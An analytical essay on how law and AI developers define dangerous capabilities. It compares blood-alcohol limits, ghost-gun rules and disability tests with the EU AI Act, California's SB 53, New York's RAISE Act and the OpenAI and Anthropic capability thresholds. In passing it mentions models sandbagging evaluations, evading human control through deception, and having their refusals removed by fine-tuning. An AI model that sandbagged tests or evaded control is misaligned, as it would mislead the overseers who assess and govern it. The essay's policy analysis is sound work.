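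*Unrepresentative participants* may make the results too low or too high. Most people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates from around Boston, who worked fixed hours and weren't allowed to study at home. Of those with the models, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined attacker might use the model more skilfully and for longer. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. A trial also reports an average, whereas the attackers who matter may be the few people who would gain most from the model.

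These problems limit what a developer can claim from one trial, but they don't justify going back to benchmarks alone, which the leading models now pass too easily for the results to rule anything out. The six-monthly schedule proposed in METR's post works only if the developer can still tighten safeguards after a bad result. A developer can't do that once it has released a model's weights openly, so it has to run the trial before the release, however long the trial takes.

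## How law makes statements about ability precise

Developers who run an uplift trial choose the attacker, the baseline and the margin. Legislators have to word such choices so that a court can apply them to a company that wants to avoid them. They have long done this for abilities unrelated to AI. What a person or an object can do may determine whether a driver has committed a crime, whether a box of parts needs a serial number or whether an injured worker receives benefits.

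### Drink-driving: a number in place of a judgement

Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 made it an offence to drive while so affected by alcohol or drugs as to be "incapable of having proper control" of the vehicle, and the 1960 Act kept the phrase. It describes what makes a drunk driver dangerous, but the driver's incapacity is hard to prove because the driver is sober by the time of the trial. Hong Kong's law uses the same words. The legal information site CLIC lists the usual evidence there, such as erratic driving, a smell of alcohol or a failure to walk in a straight line, all of which the defendant can dispute.

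In the 1966 House of Commons debate that Hansard records as *Road Safety Bill*, Barbara Castle, the Minister of Transport, said that prosecutors rarely charged drivers who had less than 150 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and that the courts acquitted a very high proportion of those who were charged. A speaker in another Hansard debate said that a driver at about that level was 25 times as likely to cause an accident as one who had not been drinking, and that a driver at 80 milligrams was four times as likely.

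Castle's bill became the Road Safety Act 1967, which made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, however well the person drove. The British Medical Association had recommended the figure. Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, explained in 1970 that courts no longer had to rely on witnesses' opinions of a driver's ability. In 2012, courts in England and Wales convicted 96% of the roughly 49,000 people charged with driving over the limit.

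Parliament defined the measurement as well as the limit. The *Road Traffic Act 1972* applied the limit to the proportion of alcohol in the driver's blood when the driver gave the specimen, as measured by a laboratory test, so a driver whose level rose above the limit between the roadside and the police station was guilty. The equivalent for an AI model would be a law that defined a capability as a score on a named test with named settings.

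A numerical limit misclassifies some people. Castle claimed only that alcohol above the limit impairs the great majority of drivers, so a few who still drive capably commit an offence. Later research found that most drivers are worse at some important skills at only 20 milligrams, so many impaired drivers are under the limit. Prosecutors in Britain can still charge them, because the *Road Traffic Act 1988* keeps a separate offence of driving while unfit through drink or drugs.

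Drivers also can't easily tell when they have reached 80 milligrams. Castle had once equated the limit with six pints of beer or six large whiskies, but she withdrew the comparison because people vary. When an MP asked how a driver without a breathalyser was supposed to know, she replied that the only safe course was not to drink before driving. She didn't regard the figure as permanent, and the bill let the minister change it with the approval of both Houses.

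The number didn't end the arguments either. By 2011 the higher courts had made almost 800 decisions on points of law about drink- and drug-driving. Much of the argument had moved from whether the defendant could drive to whether the police had followed the procedure.

### Unfinished guns: a list of factors

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Companies later began selling kits that people could assemble into guns at home. Some sellers argued that the kits weren't firearms and so didn't need serial numbers or background checks. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

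In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily complete it. The rule defines "readily" as in a way that is fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, but not necessarily the quickest or easiest. The factors include the time, expertise and equipment required and how easily the buyer can get missing parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* also lists scope, feasibility and expense. In the draft that Small Arms Review printed, no single factor was decisive. Blocks of metal and other raw materials don't count as firearms, even though a skilled machinist could make a gun from them.

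The challengers argued that the Act could never cover a kit, even a complete one, so the Court only had to show that it covered some kits. Its example was "Buy Build Shoot", a kit that contains every necessary part and takes about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. The Act lists starter guns as weapons, although they also need work before they can fire a projectile. Finishing the kit took no more time, expertise or special equipment than converting a starter gun, so the Court counted it as a firearm too. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the Act.

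This method lets the law keep serving its purpose as technology changes. Congress could not have foreseen 3D-printed parts in 1968, but "readily" could apply to them without an amendment. ATF also pointed out that judges had repeatedly rejected claims that the word was too vague in the law on machine guns, including in a 1973 case.

The list of factors leaves people with borderline cases uncertain. A seller whose kit takes six hours and a drill press to complete can't tell from the list whether it is a firearm, and the factors may conflict, as when a conversion is cheap but slow. The judges settled the easy case by comparing the kit with the starter gun. Without such a reference case, a list would leave them much more discretion.

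### Disability benefits: standard conditions

American social security law defines disability as the inability to do any substantial gainful activity because of a medical condition that has lasted at least 12 months, or is expected to last that long or end in death. Almost anyone can do some work for ten minutes on a good day, so the definition would be useless without a rule about the circumstances in which a person must be able to work.

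The Social Security Administration assesses "residual functional capacity", the most a person can still do despite their limitations. Under a 1996 ruling, this normally means what they can do in a work setting for eight hours a day, five days a week, or on an equivalent schedule. A woman who can lift 20 pounds once, but must then lie down for the afternoon, can't do a job that requires such lifting. The regulations also sort jobs by physical demand. Sedentary work involves lifting no more than 10 pounds at a time, and light work no more than 20.

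It also doesn't matter whether there is a vacancy near the claimant's home or whether an employer would hire them, so the test is one of general ability, like that of the tennis player who is miles from a court. A claimant who refuses, without good reason, prescribed treatment that would restore their ability to work will normally get no benefits. The agency is interested in what the person could do after reasonable efforts to improve their performance, much as testers are when they elicit a model's abilities.

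Claimants have the burden of proving that they can't do their previous work. The agency then has to produce evidence that there are enough other jobs they could do.

Standard conditions let examiners in different cities apply the same test to different claimants. They also exclude circumstances that may matter a great deal to one person, such as an employer who would let him work four good hours a day. They suit only the purpose they were chosen for. Employers need someone who can work reliably all week, but a burglar needs to open the safe only once. If a law copied the disability rule and required the ability to hack "on a regular and continuing basis", it would treat models that succeed in 3% of attempts as unable to hack.

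### The case for leaving some words vague

A precise number can still leave doubtful cases. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, describes an Ontario regulation that banned catching a bullfrog in certain areas unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. The drafters had avoided "large bullfrog", but a curved tibia might measure four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape, and a frog might have one long tibia and one short. Endicott concludes that lawmakers can't eliminate vagueness from law.

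Lawmakers may not want a rule to be precise. Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* discusses a rule against vehicles in a park and a boy with a skateboard. A judge has reason to let him in if the council wanted to reduce pollution, but reason to keep him out if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Vague wording leaves the decision to someone who knows the facts of the case and can consider the rule's purpose.

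Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, agrees that legislators sometimes do better to pass a vague law and leave the hard cases to courts or agencies than to try to draft a precise one. But he warns that courts may have no special expertise in the subject, and that uncertainty about liability doesn't reliably make people more careful. He also thinks a word like "reasonable" is useful because it combines several considerations that have no common unit, and that its vagueness is only a side effect.

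This argument depends on who makes the later decision. An agency or a court can be wrong about a model, but neither profits from selling it. If a vague AI law leaves the details to the developer, the company that benefits from a finding that its model lacks a dangerous capability also decides what that finding means.

### Models that someone could easily modify

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used wording very like the gun law's. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

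A model counted under the order even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous capability. The order therefore treated ability as a property of the underlying model. This agrees with Harding and Sharadin, who think a perfect filter hides a model's ability without removing it.

Deciding whether a model could be "easily modified" required a judgement about fine-tuning, and the firearms factors fit that judgement well: how long the training takes, what it costs, how much skill and computing it needs, and whether the person can get the data. The hypothetical model that learned to exploit 40% of security flaws from 100 worked solutions would surely qualify. A model that needs a million worked solutions has a much weaker case, since it is more like the block of metal. Most real models would fall in between, and the order named no example to compare them with,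 as the firearms law did with the starter gun. The government could have named a reference modification, such as the amount of training that removes refusals from a published open-weight model.

The order also required developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, but not to prove that their models were safe. Until officials worked out better technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules it proposed in 2024 and before any court had ruled on what "easily" meant.

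### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

This definition compares a model with other models and mentions no task or attacker. As the leading models improve, a model that once met the definition may no longer meet it, though it would be just as useful to someone making a weapon. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention harm, covering serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but it gives no figures for deaths or damage.

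In practice, most of the work falls to a number. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just over the threshold of 10^25.

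A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by sending "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply.

The rebuttal is an inability claim, which the developer must prove. But the Act doesn't specify a success rate, a confidence level or a set of tasks. One company might submit 3,000 failed attempts at each dangerous task and another a page of benchmark scores, and the Commission would have to decide each case on its merits. Developers also plan their computing in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before they have a finished model to test. An argument made that early has to rely largely on forecasts.

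Below 10^25, the Commission can still place a model in the class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, but the burden of justifying the decision shifts to the Commission. An annex lists what to consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users.

The Act therefore combines a number with a list of factors, much as British law combines the alcohol limit with the older offence of unfitness. One large difference is that a developer whose model exceeds the Act's number may argue that the model is harmless, while a driver over the alcohol limit can't escape conviction by proving that he drove perfectly.

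### What the Code of Practice requires of testers

Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The voluntary Code of Practice provides much of the detail and requires every signatory to assess four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

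The Code's rules on elicitation are unusually specific. Testers must use techniques at least as good as the state of the art to reduce two risks. They might fail to bring out what the model can do, and the model might deceive them, for example by sandbagging. The Code suggests adjusting the computing budget, rate limits, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. It then sets two minimum standards:

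- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment.
- They must match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools that the developer plans to provide. If the developer knows of tools that people already use with similar models, it has to include those as well unless it can rule out such use.

The second standard would have prevented Team A's mistake. If the developer expected customers to connect the model to a command line, Team A would have had to test it with one.

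The first is the standard that Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, which now has legal weight. How strict it is depends on the scenarios the developer writes. A developer that considers only a lone novice has to match a novice's skill at prompting, while one that considers a criminal group has to match the group's. The Commission's AI Office therefore has to ask whether the developer left out a likely attacker before it can judge whether the elicitation was adequate.

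Under the Code, testers also need enough computing for long and repeated runs, enough engineering help to find the software faults and refusals that artificially lower a score, and enough time, for which the Code gives 20 business days as an example. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. These rules address several of the faults that METR and AISI found when they read failed runs.

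Developers must also define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. It doesn't set a success-rate threshold either, so two signatories could both follow the elicitation rules, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions.

A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by some other adequate means and show the Commission that it has done so.

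### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model in one of three ways:

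- It gives expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition in SB 53 is less exact than its figures make it look. The figures specify an amount of damage rather than a level of model capability, which is what a tester has to measure, and the law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A developer that had measured how much its model helps novices make a toxin would still have to estimate how many novices will try and how many people a successful attack would injure, and then decide what total risk is acceptable, because SB 53 doesn't specify any of these.

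The words "single incident" also narrow the law. If a model acting alone committed 1,000 unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would arguably be a separate incident far below the limit.

The Act does not define "materially contribute." The phrase plainly covers a model that designs a weapon from start to finish and excludes one that corrects the attacker's spelling. The hard cases resemble the laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which people with models got further at most steps but didn't finish more often. An uplift study can show that a model raises the success rate among many people, but a court would have to decide how much the model contributed to one attack, and might never learn whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

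SB 53 specifies part of the counterfactual baseline. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's model. This prevents successive companies from each adding a little danger and comparing themselves only with the previous one.

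The exclusion leaves two difficulties. The first is deciding what counts as "substantially similar". If a model takes the steps of a procedure from 40 papers and puts them in the right order, every fact was already public, but the assembled procedure may not have been. The second is that the exclusion covers only information. A model that examines a photograph of a novice's cell culture and explains why the cells are dying gives advice that no website has given in that form, and a model that carries out a cyberattack is acting rather than providing information.

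The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They choose the thresholds themselves. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

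In California, the state's attorney general has to show that a developer broke a rule, for instance by not following its own framework, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe before releasing it. One rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This rule can apply to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A company that announced that its model could not help with a cyberattack, based on ten failed runs, would have some difficulty arguing that the announcement was reasonable.

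### New York's first and second versions

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model "caused or materially enabled". The higher casualty figure made this definition narrower than California's, but the bill was stricter because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

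Under the bill, harm inflicted by another person, such as an attacker using the model, counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions gave a court more guidance than "materially contribute" does.

The bill required a developer to describe how it would test whether people could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. These are among the conditions that testers most often leave out. The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one. Such a model can gain much of the original's ability with far less training.

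New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. That ban would have made release depend on an inability claim. The revised Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

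### Which elements the laws settle

The table compares the EU rules and California's with the elements of a complete inability claim.

| Element | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testers get the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Not fixed |
| Task and success criterion | Four areas of risk; developers choose the tasks | Three kinds of conduct and a scale of harm; developers choose the tasks |
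| Success rate and confidence | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Elicitation and fine-tuning | State of the art; must match likely misusers and expected use | Not fixed |
| Actor and resources | Developers describe them in scenarios | Not fixed |
| Counterfactual baseline | Not fixed for uplift | Public sources other than foundation models, for information only |
| Period of validity | Assessment before release and again when specified conditions arise | Report with each new or substantially changed model; yearly review of the framework |
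| Burden of proof | Developer above 10^25 operations; Commission below | Attorney general |

The EU rules regulate the effort that goes into a test but give little guidance on how bad the outcome would have to be, while California's law describes the outcome in detail and leaves the test to the company. A developer subject to both has to combine them, for example by using the EU Code's elicitation standard to investigate the 50-person harm described in California's law.

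Neither fixes a success rate. This omission matters most, because without a rate a regulator has no basis for saying that a developer recorded too few failed attempts to show that its model lacks an ability. Legislators may have had good reason not to set one, since the right threshold depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, and a single figure for every harm would be arbitrary. They could still have required each developer to state its own threshold and confidence level, so that the regulator would at least know what the company meant by "cannot".

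### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Both laws use training compute, the number of operations performed in training, to decide which models they cover. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it roughly against the hardware and electricity used, and a model can't change it by sandbagging. It also tracks general ability fairly well among models trained at about the same time with similar methods.

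A blood-alcohol test measures what is in the driver's body when he gives the specimen. Training compute is closer to the number of drinks he bought, the kind of figure Castle refused to put in her bill because the same amount affects people differently. Legislators who adopted a training-compute threshold may nevertheless have had something like the blood-alcohol limit in mind.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released by a Chinese company in December 2024, used about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Its developer nevertheless reported that it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time.

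Better methods make this more common. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. In four years it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, and many more people could afford to create a model with the same ability. Meanwhile, a fixed threshold would cover more and more models that are ordinary for their time.

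Much of what makes a model dangerous also happens after training. The larger token budgets that helped models so much on AISI's cyber tasks added nothing to their training compute, and fine-tuning usually adds very little. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals with a few hundred examples takes far less than that, so the original developer has to anticipate the change.

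Counting the operations can be awkward because developers often use one model to write training data for another, and it isn't obvious whose total should include that work. The preamble to the EU Act counts generating this synthetic data, along with fine-tuning before release. California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. A company could therefore exceed a threshold under one method of counting but not another.

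The right threshold may also depend on the harm. The 2023 order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower than its general one, on the assumption that a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field. The EU presumption and California's definition have no lower threshold for such models.

These faults are tolerable if regulators use compute only to decide which developers have to test their models. A false alarm then means some extra testing, which a company can afford if it is training at this scale, since that costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The faults are much more serious if anyone treats the threshold as evidence of what a model can do. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls outside the EU presumption, but that is almost no evidence of whether it can break into a network.

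The European Commission can designate individual models that fall below the EU's threshold. It can also amend the threshold without new legislation, much as Castle's bill allowed a minister to change the alcohol limit. California has no way to cover models below its threshold until the legislature changes the definition, although from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update it. Changing the thresholds would keep the laws aimed at the largest models, but it would not help with a small model that someone has trained well for one dangerous task.

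## How AI developers word and apply capability thresholds

The European and Californian rules leave developers to decide at what level a capability becomes dangerous. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. Each of these safety policies sets capability thresholds, which are levels at which the company must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or tightening security. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

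A company usually writes a threshold before any of its models reach it, so the wording has to cover systems and tests that don't exist yet. Someone then has to decide whether a finished model meets the threshold as worded.

### What the thresholds specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for a model that reaches Critical.

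The table breaks down one threshold from each field.

| | Biology, High | Cyber, Critical | AI research, High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| Actor | A "novice" | The model, given only a general goal | Every OpenAI researcher |
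| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | None | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Success | The novice can create a known biological or chemical threat | The model devises and carries out the attack | The model has the same effect as giving each researcher such an assistant |
| Success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A model can also reach the Critical cyber level by finding and exploiting zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about. It must do this without human intervention, for flaws of every severity, and in many well-protected critical systems.

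An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts and one that works every time could both fit this wording. OpenAI covers the test conditions better in a separate part of the framework. Its testers should use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, they should also fine-tune the model.

The Critical threshold for AI research is more exact than the others. One way a model can reach it is by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from its o1 model to o3, completed in about four weeks.

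Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes two levels for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons and CB-2 to novel ones. For AI research, the card considers whether the model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A doubling is a specific amount, but a company could measure "pace" in many ways.

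### "Meaningful", "significantly" and "novice"

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which includes a biology graduate who has never handled a virus. Such people may gain more from a model than complete beginners do. Most of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial had less experience than that, so its results may understate the uplift relevant to this threshold.

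The framework does not specify how large an effect counts as "meaningful." The hypothetical model raised a novice's chance of making a toxin from 0.1% to 0.5%. One assessor could call that fivefold increase meaningful, while another could dismiss it as a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The framework also says the assistance must enable novices to create the threat, which could mean either that a few novices succeed who would otherwise have failed or that a typical novice succeeds.

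"Significantly" causes a different confusion, because a significant effect is large in ordinary English but can be small in statistics.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. Anthropic therefore did not treat significant uplift to such attackers as enough to reach CB-2, and the rest of the threshold's wording also mattered.

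### Whether OpenAI still compares with 2021

The baseline for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" comes from the phrase that follows it, which specifies the tools available in 2021. People then had search engines and scientific papers but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

OpenAI wrote this in April 2025 and appears not to have replaced it by November 2026. When the company announced a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it said the framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI (2026)). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, restates the High threshold as meaningful assistance to novices, without mentioning 2021 or using the word "counterfactual". The card only summarises the framework, so it doesn't change the rule.

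With a fixed baseline, OpenAI can't argue that a model falls below High because a rival's model is just as helpful. The company uses a moving baseline later, when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then considers the risk from other developers' models. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

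### From test scores to a verdict: Astra and biology

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that the company chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff collect the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. It can weigh all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation.

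OpenAI used four tests on laboratory problems to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High threshold in biology. The cut-off for the tacit-knowledge test is the experts' consensus score, and the cut-offs for the other three are roughly the scores that the best fifth of experts reached.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
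| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI marked it correct on the 16 of 60 questions where it refused to answer or withheld the dangerous part.

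These cut-offs are exact, but linking them to the threshold takes judgement. None of the four tests involves novices attempting a task or measures what people could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main things novices lack, and that a model which matches good experts on written questions could supply it. The 36.4% figure is also somewhat fragile, because OpenAI took it from only 12 experts and it depends on the scores of two or three of them.

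For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, including one on predicting which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package properly. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four. It came closest on the virus-shell test, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. OpenAI based the other three cut-offs partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes all four cut-offs as preliminary.

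OpenAI concluded from these results that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. But a model can also reach Critical in biology by operating laboratory equipment to produce a threat from start to finish without human help, even if the threat is not new. Failing design tests is only weak evidence that a model can't do this. OpenAI plans to test for other routes to Critical as well.

### Astra and the Critical cyber level

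On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, but gives no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

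On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It reported these results:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data.
- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws, disclosed more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days along the way.
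- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI's announcement gives no score that would have counted as Critical, so OpenAI had to judge these results against the wording of the threshold. That is difficult because the framework requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert-led tests OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. The announcement also describes the level as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", whereas the framework allows no human intervention at all. For example, a person who picks the target and restarts a stuck run is intervening, but not guiding each step.

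In this case the looser reading led to more caution. But the published wording would also have let OpenAI reach the opposite verdict by arguing that two systems are not many.

Outside tests confirm a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's results on Zero Energy also show an improvement. But OpenAI hasn't tied the Critical level to any solve rate, so a rate of 38% doesn't show whether a model is Critical.

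In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Because researchers worked with the model, those totals don't show what it can do without human intervention.

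OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and promised that once one did, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical two weeks later, apparently before publishing a revision.

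OpenAI can fairly reply that it had specified stricter controls by then and made a real sacrifice by delaying work. But it alone judged whether those controls were adequate for a Critical model.

### Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with the same additional biological safeguards as two earlier models. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but decided that it doesn't have CB-2 capabilities.

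In the card's summary, Anthropic bases its reasoning on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had also placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. The summary states no score that would have put the model at CB-2, so experts must judge which weaknesses disqualify a model.

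Comparing a model with its predecessor is sensible if the earlier verdict was sound and the two models are alike, but any error in the earlier verdict carries over to the new one. A series of modest improvements could also add up to crossing the threshold without any one model differing much from the last. To guard against this, Anthropic would have to compare each model with the threshold as well, which is easier if the threshold includes some tasks that a CB-2 model would complete.

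Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the policy. Results from before and after such a change are hard to compare unless the company applies both wordings to the same model.

### A sustained doubling in the pace of AI development

The same report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. In the summary of the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic instead says it found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It adds that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers and engineers.

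The finding has three conditions, and each makes a doubling harder to establish. The doubling must be sustained, so a burst of progress that lasts a month doesn't count. It must be attributable to AI, which excludes progress that comes from a human researcher's new idea or from more computing power. It must also be a doubling in how fast the company's models improve, and people can work much faster without the models improving much faster.

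Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast at half of their work but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run. A ten-day project then takes 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 days, so the pace rises by a factor of only 1.6. To double the pace, the fourfold speedup would have to apply to two thirds of the work. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that staff were about four times as productive but progress didn't speed up fourfold, and that early claims of large gains from AI didn't hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

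No benchmark can measure this threshold directly, because it concerns the whole company. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, with no comparable company to use as a control. Its measurements also come from work that people did with earlier models, while the decision concerns a new one.

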